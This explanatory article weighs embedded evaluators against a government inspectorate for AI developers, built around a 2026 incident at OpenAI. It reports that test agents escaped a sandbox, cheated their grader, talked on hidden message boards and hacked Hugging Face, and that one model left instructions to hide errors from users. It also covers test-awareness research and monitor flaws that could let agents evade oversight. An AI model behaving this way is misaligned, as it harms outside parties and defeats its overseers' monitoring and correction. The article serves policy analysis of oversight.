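# Who should inspect AI companies: evaluators embedded in the firms or an independent government inspectorate?

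## Who could inspect an AI company?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. It is hard for outsiders to judge how well these companies handle the dangers of their work, because most of the evidence is in internal documents, unreleased models and the memories of staff. Some developers have begun to admit embedded evaluators, people from an outside organisation who work inside a developer for a period to assess its safety, under an agreement whose terms the developer largely sets. The main alternative is a government inspectorate, a public body whose main task is to inspect firms for safety, with legal rights of access that do not depend on the firm's consent.

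In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran them as agents, which take a series of actions on a computer by themselves, inside a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine that was supposed to have no route to the open internet. The sequence of events comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents found flaws in a shared piece of OpenAI's software and used them to reach the internet. From 11 July they broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to try to pass the test. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this. Hugging Face caught the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July,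 its staff connected it to the breach the next day, and the company went public on 21 July. No public body had a clear claim to investigate. Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under the state's AI law, judged that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, in a Guardian article quoted at length in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, wrote that no agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts. They added that the only people known to have examined the incident were three outside researchers, who did so over six days with OpenAI's consent.

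### Four tasks of oversight

Oversight covers four tasks, which different bodies can carry out. Someone sets the standard for how safe a developer has to be and what it must do to get there. Someone inspects the firm to find out whether it meets that standard. If it does not, someone decides what must change, and someone enforces that decision with fines, a court order or the loss of a licence.

No single body in California sets safety standards for AI developers, inspects them and orders changes. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) makes large developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. But a California Assembly analysis says the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for those disclosures, so in practice each developer writes its own. The act gives nobody the job of inspecting. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required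 annual third-party audits of developers' safety practices, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, according to Mission Local. After the July break-in, it was at first up to OpenAI to decide what had to change. Then in November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If he wins, a court will have made a safety decision about a frontier developer at least four months after the break-in and without any inspector's report required by law.

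American aviation keeps the inspecting of accidents separate on purpose. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, determines the probable cause of every civil aviation accident in the country and issues recommendations, and it leaves the ordering of changes to others. One advantage is that an investigator who never approved the aircraft has no earlier approval to defend. (The separation isn't perfect: the NTSB also hears appeals in enforcement cases over aviation and mariner certificates.)

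Bank regulators both inspect firms and decide what they must do. Lawyers call this supervision, meaning continuing oversight of a firm by officials who may demand information and use judgement about what to examine and what to require. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, proposes extending supervision to AI developers. A developer could train a model above some threshold of computing power only if it submitted to it. Officials could read internal documents, observe meetings and interview employees at any level. They could respond with anything from informal advice to delaying a release or, in extreme cases, revoking a licence. The stronger responses amount to a stop power, the legal authority to delay, restrict or halt the training, internal use or release of a model.

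Wills acknowledges that wide discretion can become arbitrary, and that a firm may not know in advance what will satisfy its supervisor. He also sees a danger of regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the interests of the firms it regulates over those of the public. He thinks the milder form, in which supervisors become too deferential, is a particular risk where the firms can pay far higher salaries than the government.

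All the other tasks depend on inspection. If nobody checks whether a firm meets a standard, others have only the firm's promise that it will. A judge or minister who has to rely on the firm's own account of events will decide based on what the firm chose to include.

### The candidates

Seven kinds of body could plausibly inspect an AI company. They are listed here by how much control the developer has over them, from most to least, rather than by how physically close they work to its staff.

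The developer's internal safety team tests models and writes risk assessments, and it probably knows the systems better than any outsider will. Contracted testers are outside organisations that the developer hires to test a particular model, typically before release. Embedded evaluators see more than contracted testers do. At best they have employee-level access, which means the same access to systems, documents, messages and colleagues as the developer's own research staff.

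A licensed private verifier is a private body that a government has approved to assess AI systems or developers. American proposals call it an independent verification organisation, or IVO. In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue for the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would license such bodies to judge whether developers' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risk within acceptable bounds. They support the bill partly because the verifiers would be separate from the developers, unlike an industry-funded watchdog, which the developers would jointly set up and fund.

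The remaining two are public. A sector regulator oversees one industry or one type of harm, such as aviation, medicines or data protection, and would add AI developers to its existing work. Something similar was already under way by October 2026. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, was likely to escalate a probe of OpenAI and other developers. A dedicated government inspectorate would oversee only the AI industry.

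| Inspector | Who appoints it | Who pays it | Where its right of access comes from | Who receives its findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal safety team | The developer's managers | The developer, through salaries | Employment, on terms the managers set | Managers, sometimes the board |
| Contracted tester | The developer | Usually the developer, sometimes donors | A contract for one piece of work | The developer, and others as far as the contract allows |
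| Embedded evaluator | An outside organisation, with the developer's agreement | The outside organisation or the developer | An agreement with the developer | The developer and the outside organisation, and the public as far as the agreement allows |
| Licensed private verifier (IVO) | The developer or a public authority, from a list of approved bodies | Usually the developer | Law, or the rules of the licensing scheme | The developer and the licensing authority |
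| Industry-funded watchdog | A board that the developers set up | The developers jointly | Membership rules | The watchdog's board and its members |
| Sector regulator | The government or legislature | Taxes or a levy | Law, within one industry or type of harm | The regulator, and the courts or public as the law provides |
| Dedicated government inspectorate | The government or legislature | Taxes or a levy | Law, covering the firm's safety work as a whole | The inspectorate, and the government, legislature or public as the law provides |

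The rows for verifiers and watchdogs describe common designs, and a particular statute or charter could fill them in differently.

Industry money appears almost everywhere in the table, and how it reaches the inspector matters a good deal. In a company-pays model, the inspected firm chooses and pays its inspector, and may choose a different one next time. A levy is a compulsory charge on regulated firms that funds their regulator, so a firm owes it even if it dislikes the regulator's findings.

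Developers usually give outsiders access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing*). Government status alone does not remove this dependence on developers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models by agreement with developers, so its access is closer to a contracted tester's than to an inspectorate's. Its American counterpart is the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which also tests frontier models.

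### Presence and independence

Where inspectors work does not determine how independent they are of the company. A resident inspector is a government inspector stationed permanently at the inspected site. Resident inspectors work close to the people they inspect, but the state appoints and pays them and the law gives them access. A private audit firm has its own offices, but it may be able to visit the developer only by invitation and may need the developer to renew its contract. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors but evidently don't think that physical distance is enough. They ask for mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop for a friendly auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing in either direction.

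The OpenAI case contains both combinations. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* reports that the outside researchers worked on the company's premises and took no payment from it. They had still agreed not to investigate the company's own conduct, so being financially independent did not leave them free to choose their questions. Bonta was not based at OpenAI, but he could compel answers. He served a subpoena at the end of September, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, about eleven weeks after the break-in. Inspectors who use legal power from outside a company tend to act late, which is the best argument for also giving them a place on site.

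An inspector with legal powers or staff inside a firm may still be unable to tell when the firm is misleading it. Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, and auditors can rule out material deception by the company only at the highest level. They judge that the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. They wrote about private auditors, but a government inspector reading the same logs would face much the same technical difficulty.

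### Testing a model and inspecting a company

To test a model, an evaluator gives it tasks and records what it does. ExploitGym, the test behind the July incident, has 898 tasks, each requiring the model to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. Such a test shows how one model behaves under one set of conditions. Inspecting a company means examining the people and systems around the model: who can copy it, what monitoring runs while it works, what happens after an alarm, and whether managers follow their published safety policy.

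Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", meaning conclusions about a whole organisation drawn from one part examined alone. They say that risk comes from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices, and that a company can cause harm with a model it never releases.

According to OpenAI's chronology, an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in a store of software packages on 12 May, and the note grew into a message board. By 26 May an agent had reached the internet. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity in late May. On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over the package store, and on 4 July their traffic crashed it. The security team closed one route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the store, and the cybersecurity tests resumed. But the leaders of that response did not know about the message board or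 understand what the agents' communication meant. By 8 July the agents had a new board and had reached the internet again.

A test of hacking ability would have shown that the AI was a capable hacker, but not that what one team saw in May had failed to reach the people who needed it in July. The scores would also have been misleading, because most of the agents had already found the correct answers by cheating, and OpenAI's grading code did not check how they got them. An inspector entitled to read incident records and talk to both teams might have noticed that the first team's information had not reached the second. This is conjecture. OpenAI's own security staff missed the problem despite having far better access than any visiting inspector would have.

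The extent of the company's blame is still disputed, and testing a model can't settle that either. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Bonta goes further and alleges that OpenAI's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety; OpenAI replies that he has singled it out over a problem every major developer has found, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. Settling the dispute would take internal messages and sworn interviews.

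Inspecting companies matters more as risk shifts to the period before release. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, call the July break-in the first known autonomous cyber incident by systems not yet available to the public, and they expect others. Developers are likely to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models. The models they use internally will often be more capable than any on sale and may run with fewer safeguards, especially in tests of the limits of their capabilities. If developers also use those models to speed up research, the gap between what insiders and outsiders know could widen. An examination just before release would come after this internal use had already taken place.

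SB 53 gives the state limited information about what happens inside AI firms. Large developers must send it periodic summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. They must also report "critical safety incidents", but three of the four categories Arnold and Llerena count require actual harm, from bodily injury upwards. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if the episode shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the law arguably did not oblige OpenAI to report. Under the kind of supervision Wills proposes, officials could learn of advances known only inside the firm and monitor how the developer uses its own AI tools, without waiting for a qualifying incident.

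The inspector could still be public or private. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to examine whole companies, partly so that society does not have to rely entirely on governments having the necessary expertise and speed.

Freedman and Hadfield, who also favour private verifiers, say the public knows about the summer's hacking incidents only because the companies chose to reveal them. That is a little too strong for the attack on Hugging Face, which announced it five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. The claim fits Anthropic better. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic checked its records and found that its own models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, when a contractor accidentally connected a testing environment to the internet. Nobody had noticed at the time, so a duty to report incidents would have produced no reports during those months.

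## Why might shareholders want weaker inspection than the public does?

A developer's shareholders collect the profit from releasing a model early but pay only part of the cost if it causes a very large accident. Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, and the company can pay victims no more than it owns. Some harms never lead to compensation, because nobody can prove which model caused them or each victim lost too little to sue. Owners who care only about their own money will therefore accept some risks that the public would refuse. An inspector who could delay a release, or tell outsiders why it ought to wait, would cost those owners money.

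### An invented example

Suppose a developer can release a new model now or spend another month making it safe. (All the figures are invented.) Releasing now earns an extra $100m but carries a 1% chance of an accident that does $50bn of damage. The developer would pay at most $5bn of that. The extra month would prevent the accident.

| | Developer | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from releasing a month early | $100m | $100m |
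| Cost of an accident | $5bn | $50bn |
| Expected loss at a 1% chance | $50m | $500m |
| Expected result of releasing now | $50m gain | $400m loss |

The expected loss is the cost of the accident multiplied by its probability. The developer's expected loss is $50m, which is less than the $100m it stands to gain, so it releases. Society's is $500m, so the developer should wait from society's point of view. The developer breaks even when the chance of an accident is 2% and society breaks even at 0.2%, so their interests conflict when the chance is between those two figures and align when it is higher.

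An embedded evaluator who reports only to management might find that the chance of an accident is really 1.5%. The developer's expected loss rises to $75m, which is still under $100m, so it releases anyway. If she had found a 3% chance, it would have waited, so private advice can change the decision. She can also suggest repairs. A $10m repair that halves the original 1% risk saves the developer $25m in expected payments, so it will probably agree. If the same repair costs $40m, the developer will refuse, even though society would save $250m in expected damage, because the developer still pays for only a tenth of the damage.

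Publication could change the decision. If customers read the evaluator's report and cancel $60m of orders, the gain from early release falls to $40m and the developer waits. Higher liability could do it too, once the most the developer would have to pay passes $10bn. A stop power works differently, because an official makes the decision and the developer's own calculation no longer settles it. (The official may of course get it wrong.)

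The example leaves out the benefits users get beyond what they pay. If early release were worth $600m to the public, society should favour early release too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has a personal reason to worry about delay. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* describes how he lost his father to a disease that later became curable, and he hopes AI will speed up medicine.

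A $5bn limit is also too low for the richest developers. Anthropic held $131.8bn in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), so it could pay for a $50bn accident. A company that rich would pay less than the harm it caused when the damage runs into the trillions, or when no court can establish that the company was responsible. But its gains from speed are larger too. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $5.7bn a month. It has also committed to about $895bn of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8bn due within a year. It will owe most of that money even if a release is delayed.

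Shareholders don't all have the same interests. A pension fund with shares across the whole economy has some reason to want caution, because it would lose on its other holdings if an AI accident did wide damage. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and TSMC, which bought Anthropic shares privately alongside the November listing, design or make the chips that AI companies need. When developers hurry, these four probably gain both as shareholders and as suppliers.

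### How inspectors come to depend on shareholders

Shareholders rarely deal with an inspector themselves. They elect directors, who appoint the managers who decide how to treat the inspector. Managers can pressure an inspector through pay, appointment, renewal of access and control over publication, and removing one of these leaves the others in place.

Evaluators can depend on developers for things other than money. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, receives free computing time from the developers it works with. Large tests need a lot of computing, so a developer could limit what METR can study by withdrawing its credits, without disputing any finding.

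An inspector with its own funding may still be chosen by the firm. Managers can pick someone sympathetic, or an expert in a narrow field where they expect no trouble, and then never interfere with that person's work. Company auditors have long faced this problem because their clients choose them.

Evaluators may also soften a report to protect their access for the next visit. Hatheway writes that outside groups without a relationship with the developers often can't get full access to models and training data. A group that has such a relationship knows it could lose that access by offending the developer. This kind of pressure is very hard to detect because the developer doesn't have to ask for a softer report.

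A developer that controls publication can let an inspector investigate freely and then delay or cut the report. Narrowing the inspector's questions beforehand has a similar effect, as it did when outside researchers examined OpenAI's July break-in.

An evaluator who owns shares in the developer will also lose money if her report lowers the share price. Listing makes this conflict more common, since anyone can now buy Anthropic shares. The company could also become eligible for the Nasdaq-100, an index that many investment funds copy, after 15 days of trading, so an evaluator might own a little of it through a pension. A holding that small would hardly sway anybody. The conflict is more serious for an evaluator who used to work for the developer. The Tech Portal reports that most existing holders can't sell all their shares for up to 180 days after the listing, so a recruit from Anthropic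 might be unable to remove the conflict by selling, even if she wanted to.

Hatheway says nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector and that most people able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies building them. An evaluator's next employer may well be the firm she is inspecting, which gives her a reason to be lenient. It could also be a competitor that might value someone who was hard on its rival, so job prospects can also encourage strictness.

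Once a developer's shares trade publicly, an unpublished finding of serious danger may count as inside information. The evaluator could not legally trade on it, which is a useful safeguard, but the company's lawyers would have a new reason to control when the finding is released.

### What company law can do

Directors of an ordinary company owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example. He says that even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, Musk's offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached their duties.

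Anthropic and OpenAI, unlike Google and Meta, are public benefit corporations, a legal form meant to avoid this problem. The directors of such a company must weigh shareholders' financial interests against other considerations. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares, lists these as the interests of people materially affected by its conduct and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, Anthropic also tells investors that this purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities.

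In the invented example, then, the directors of a public benefit corporation could lawfully wait the extra month, but it isn't clear that they would have to. Public benefit is much harder to measure than profit, so directors have plenty of room to decide that an early release serves humanity. Delaware law lets only shareholders sue over a failure to strike the balance, so people outside the company who might be harmed in an accident can't sue the directors for breaching that duty. There is also little experience with such companies on the stock market. Boston 25 News notes that the few listed public benefit corporations are far smaller, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, and quotes Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, who thinks the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

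Anthropic has also added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it intends to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special share that pays nothing but lets it elect four of the board's seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three, and another special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes in that election.

The trust's majority is weaker than it looks. It elects three directors outright. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* explains that it only nominates the fourth, that the board's nominating committee must consent to that director's appointment or removal, and that the founders will probably control the committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on it. The trust has no direct power to dismiss the chief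 executive. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Outsiders struggle to judge how easily the trust could be dissolved, because its governing agreement was not public in October, when loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, described the arrangements before the listing. One of the trust's four board seats was also vacant at the time.

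These arrangements protect Anthropic's managers from outside shareholders, who can't outvote the founders, but do much less to protect an inspector from the managers. The seven founders are also large owners. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241m and 245m shares for each, a stake worth about $20bn at the offering price. They have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens the personal motive but doesn't remove it, since a higher share price also means larger gifts.

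The trust might still be useful to an inspector. If embedded evaluators reported to the trustees as well as to management, their findings would reach people who own no shares but have some power over the board. The trust elected both members of the board's safety and risk committee, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. Neither made his career in AI research, so they would presumably benefit from outside technical advice. The public would still learn nothing unless somebody chose to publish the findings.

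A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI. Under the October 2025 restructuring, the foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and it took a stake of about a quarter. It therefore has more to spend on its charitable work when the share price rises, whereas Anthropic's trust gains nothing. OpenAI also agreed with California's attorney general that its directors would consider only the company's mission, and not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security. As written, that rule is stricter than the balancing that Anthropic's directors must do. It did not prevent the July break-in, which seems to have had more to do with staff failing to share what they knew than with directors choosing profit.

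It is uncertain how much a stock market listing changes all this. OpenAI filed confidential papers for one in June but had not settled on a date, and it said that some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company, according to O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value Anthropic's shares less because of its public commitments. There was no obvious sign of that on 19 November, when the company raised $81.3bn, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and the shares opened about a third above the offer price. Investors may expect the commitments to cost them little. If a safety delay proves expensive, managers and staff will see the effect in the share price within hours.

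Amodei promised on the day of the listing that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". In thezvi's reading of the filing, however, the company will accept embedded evaluators even if its competitors don't, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. Amodei may well mean his promise, but outsiders cannot enforce it, and a later chief executive could drop it.

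### Customers, courts and insurers

One objection to the incentive argument is that it ignores the business a company loses after an accident. Customers leave and the share price falls, so the owners lose far more than the damages a court awards. In the invented example, if the accident also cost the developer more than $5bn in lost business, the developer's expected loss would pass $100m and it would wait. A company worth as much as Anthropic, about $1.1tn on the shares outstanding at the offer price, has a great deal to lose this way. The objection probably holds for a visible, moderate-sized accident that everyone can trace to one developer.

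The fear of losing customers gives shareholders less reason to prevent accidents that hurt other people, and no reason to prevent those that nobody notices. Both OpenAI and Anthropic admitted in July 2026 that their models had broken into other companies' systems, yet Anthropic's revenue from July to September was 47% higher than in the previous quarter. thezvi thinks Anthropic did badly against OpenAI in those months, but mostly blames the quality of its models and its rules on keeping customers' data. Customers seem to have cared more about how well the products worked than about the break-ins. The break-ins did limited harm, and a fatal accident might have driven many more customers away. But even if every customer left, shareholders would lose no more than the company was worth, so other people would still bear most of the damage from a catastrophe that cost trillions of dollars.

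In August Meta agreed to pay up to $18bn to resolve concerns over children's safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. It had spent years resisting activist shareholders who raised the subject at its annual meetings. Legal liability can therefore impose large costs on even a very rich technology company, though slowly, and in this case some shareholders wanted more caution than the managers did. Anthropic's founders have enough votes to defeat a similar shareholder proposal on their own, which is a disadvantage of insulating managers from investors.

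Liability works best when the victims are alive, can show what caused their injury and can wait for compensation. Much of the proof in an AI case would be in the developer's logs, so an inspector's records could make lawsuits more effective. Inspection is therefore better treated as a complement to liability than as a substitute for it. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) mentions that a coalition of advocacy groups has sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. It is unclear how much a court will do about a catastrophe that has not happened.

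An insurer has its own money at stake and can demand an inspection before it agrees to cover a developer. But an ordinary liability policy covers what the developer would owe, not the accident's full cost to everyone. In the example, a fair premium is about $50m, an amount that was already too small to stop the release. If the law required the developer to compensate all the victims and insure the full $50bn, the premium would rise to around $500m and the developer would wait. However, an insurer would need to believe it could estimate the 1% risk, and there is almost no history of large AI accidents to base an estimate on. One accident might also affect many policyholders at once if they all use the same model. Insurers could sensibly cover smaller and more frequent harms, but would probably exclude or cap the largest ones.

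### Developers that ask for oversight

Some people who run AI companies want outside control, which weakens any claim that their interests always lie in avoiding it. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In September Amodei went further, arguing in an essay that slowing down by even a year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time to make their models safer.

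A developer can want this and still not slow down alone, because of competition. Suppose that in the invented example a rival is about to release a similar model, and waiting a month would cost the developer $400m in lost business. The developer will now release at any risk below 8%, instead of 2%. If an inspectorate made both companies wait, neither would lose customers to the other, and caution would cost each much less. Experts in Nolan's article likewise say that the companies want neutral rules that apply to everyone at once, with someone able to verify that a slowdown is real.

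That is a good reason to believe some developers would accept a government inspector with equal powers over all of them, but a weaker reason to trust the terms each would offer an inspector on its own. The July statement did not ask any company to slow down at the time, and most of its signers were employees, who can't commit their shareholders to anything. Developers may also want to help design the oversight they ask for. In May the White House was considering a working group of executives and officials to develop options for vetting new models, and Hatheway objected that the companies under review would be helping to design the review, which might not be able to block a release anyway.

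## What can embedded evaluators see, test and publish?

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued for slowing down. He also called for outside evaluators to work inside the companies and committed Anthropic to letting them in whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day to match him. He promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

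On 22 September, OpenAI named four areas it wanted outside assessors to test and seven principles for their work. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one principle gives the company time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it.

A week later OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that no court can enforce. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories promised to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that promise by hiring an auditor for one narrow job, so the accord requires much less than Altman offered. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that when OpenAI announced its first embedded evaluators in November, it said the evaluators supported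 its commitments under the accord. thezvi noticed that the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge.

### What outside testing misses

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, a group that specialises in detecting deception by AI models, explains why that is too late. One reason is that a model can do damage during internal use, and another is that much of the risk lies in the procedures around the model. Apollo adds that tests of a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

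Apollo is right about the timing, but that doesn't mean an embedded evaluator would have stopped the attack. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, many researchers, including Apollo's, think a permanent outside presence could have stopped it. That seems optimistic, given that OpenAI's own staff failed to pass on what they noticed in May. An outsider would have had to be in touch with the right team, understand what the team had seen and report it.

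Ordinary testing is also less reliable because models increasingly recognise when they are in a test and may behave better as a result. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on o3, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. When researchers removed the reasoning in which o3 speculated that it was in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%, and when they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who can only send questions and read answers can't run this experiment, because it requires editing the model's reasoning partway through.

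Even a model's reasoning may not show that it suspects a test. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its model Mythos Preview and found signs that the model suspected a test in 6.5% of cases, though it said so in only 0.8%. Apollo therefore asks developers to give outside evaluators the raw reasoning, the model's internal activity, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and the means to train the model further. It also wants outside evaluators to get access equivalent to what the company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that the outsiders don't need it.

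Most of these requests do not strictly require evaluators to work at the company. Apollo itself suggests that they could do the sensitive work in an isolated computing environment, which a developer could in principle open to people elsewhere. The case for embedding is stronger when the evidence lies in a model's training history or in what the people who trained it know. TecnoAndroid relays an example from John Steidley of Palisade Research, a group that tests whether models resist being shut down. A model might do well on a shutdown test because its developer trained it to pass that kind of test, which evaluators could learn from the training data but not from the score alone.

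OpenAI's own monitoring has found behaviour of this sort during training. GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Someone who examined the model only after training might have found no trace of those instructions. An evaluator working alongside the training team could also ask what the team changed in response and whether the behaviour came back, and get an answer the same day.

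### Six days at OpenAI

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face incident on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI gave them two days, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones. METR published the results on 26 August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed were isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of the agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers.

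The public would probably not have learned these things so soon from anyone else. The report came out less than six weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility and a month before California's attorney general served his subpoena. The investigators also had the expertise to understand what they were given, which few public bodies could have supplied at such short notice.

But they had far too much to read. Split evenly among three people over six days, the messages and files came to nearly 4,000 per person per day, not counting the agents' reasoning. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they admitted had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that these agents' reports often left out key details or were wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. He added that there were no good methods yet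 for understanding what a large group of agents is doing and why. The finding about the attackers' motives therefore deserves more caution than the count of messages, which is easier to check.

The evaluators could not determine whether OpenAI's managers and staff had behaved responsibly, because they had agreed not to investigate the company's conduct. With more time, they could have reported more about the agents, but the same terms would still have prevented them from assessing the managers.

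OpenAI did not pay the investigators. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company offers compensation to all its outside assessors and that some decline it. The compensation can be money or free use of its models. METR refuses fees but accepts free computing from developers, so it is not wholly independent of the companies it assesses.

METR and Redwood had another arrangement with OpenAI that summer, which better shows what a longer stay can achieve. From 21 July to 11 August, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's own agents. The two could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but they were accompanied on site and could not take OpenAI's devices out of the building. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they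 found several new vulnerabilities. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Another might have let OpenAI's coding agents bypass security restrictions and act with the user's full permissions.

An outside tester without the code would have struggled to find flaws like these, and the evaluation worked well as a way of finding them. OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs, so the public had to take OpenAI's word for them. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators had given OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information and could not independently disclose its redactions.

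### OpenAI's November agreements

Extracts that OpenAI published in November 2025 show that its earlier contracts required outside testers to get its written approval before publishing research. Any result from an unreleased model was confidential. The contract terms were also confidential, so an evaluator who objected to them could not freely disclose them to the public.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo and METR had already tested OpenAI's models. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer.

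| Evaluator | What it assesses | What OpenAI opens to it | A main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, including saved copies from partway through training, with training data and monitoring records | Covers only agreed claims, models and periods |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
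| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for success | Saved copies of the model, transcripts of its work and monitoring records | Covers one training run at first |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour are any good | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests and safety documents | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |

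The engagements are short. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks from early December. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the two organizations plan a more complete assessment early in 2027. thezvi quotes OpenAI's estimate that that assessment will take about eight weeks and cover how test results affect decisions to release a model. This would be a considerable advance, because an evaluator would examine managers' decisions about the model as well as the model itself.

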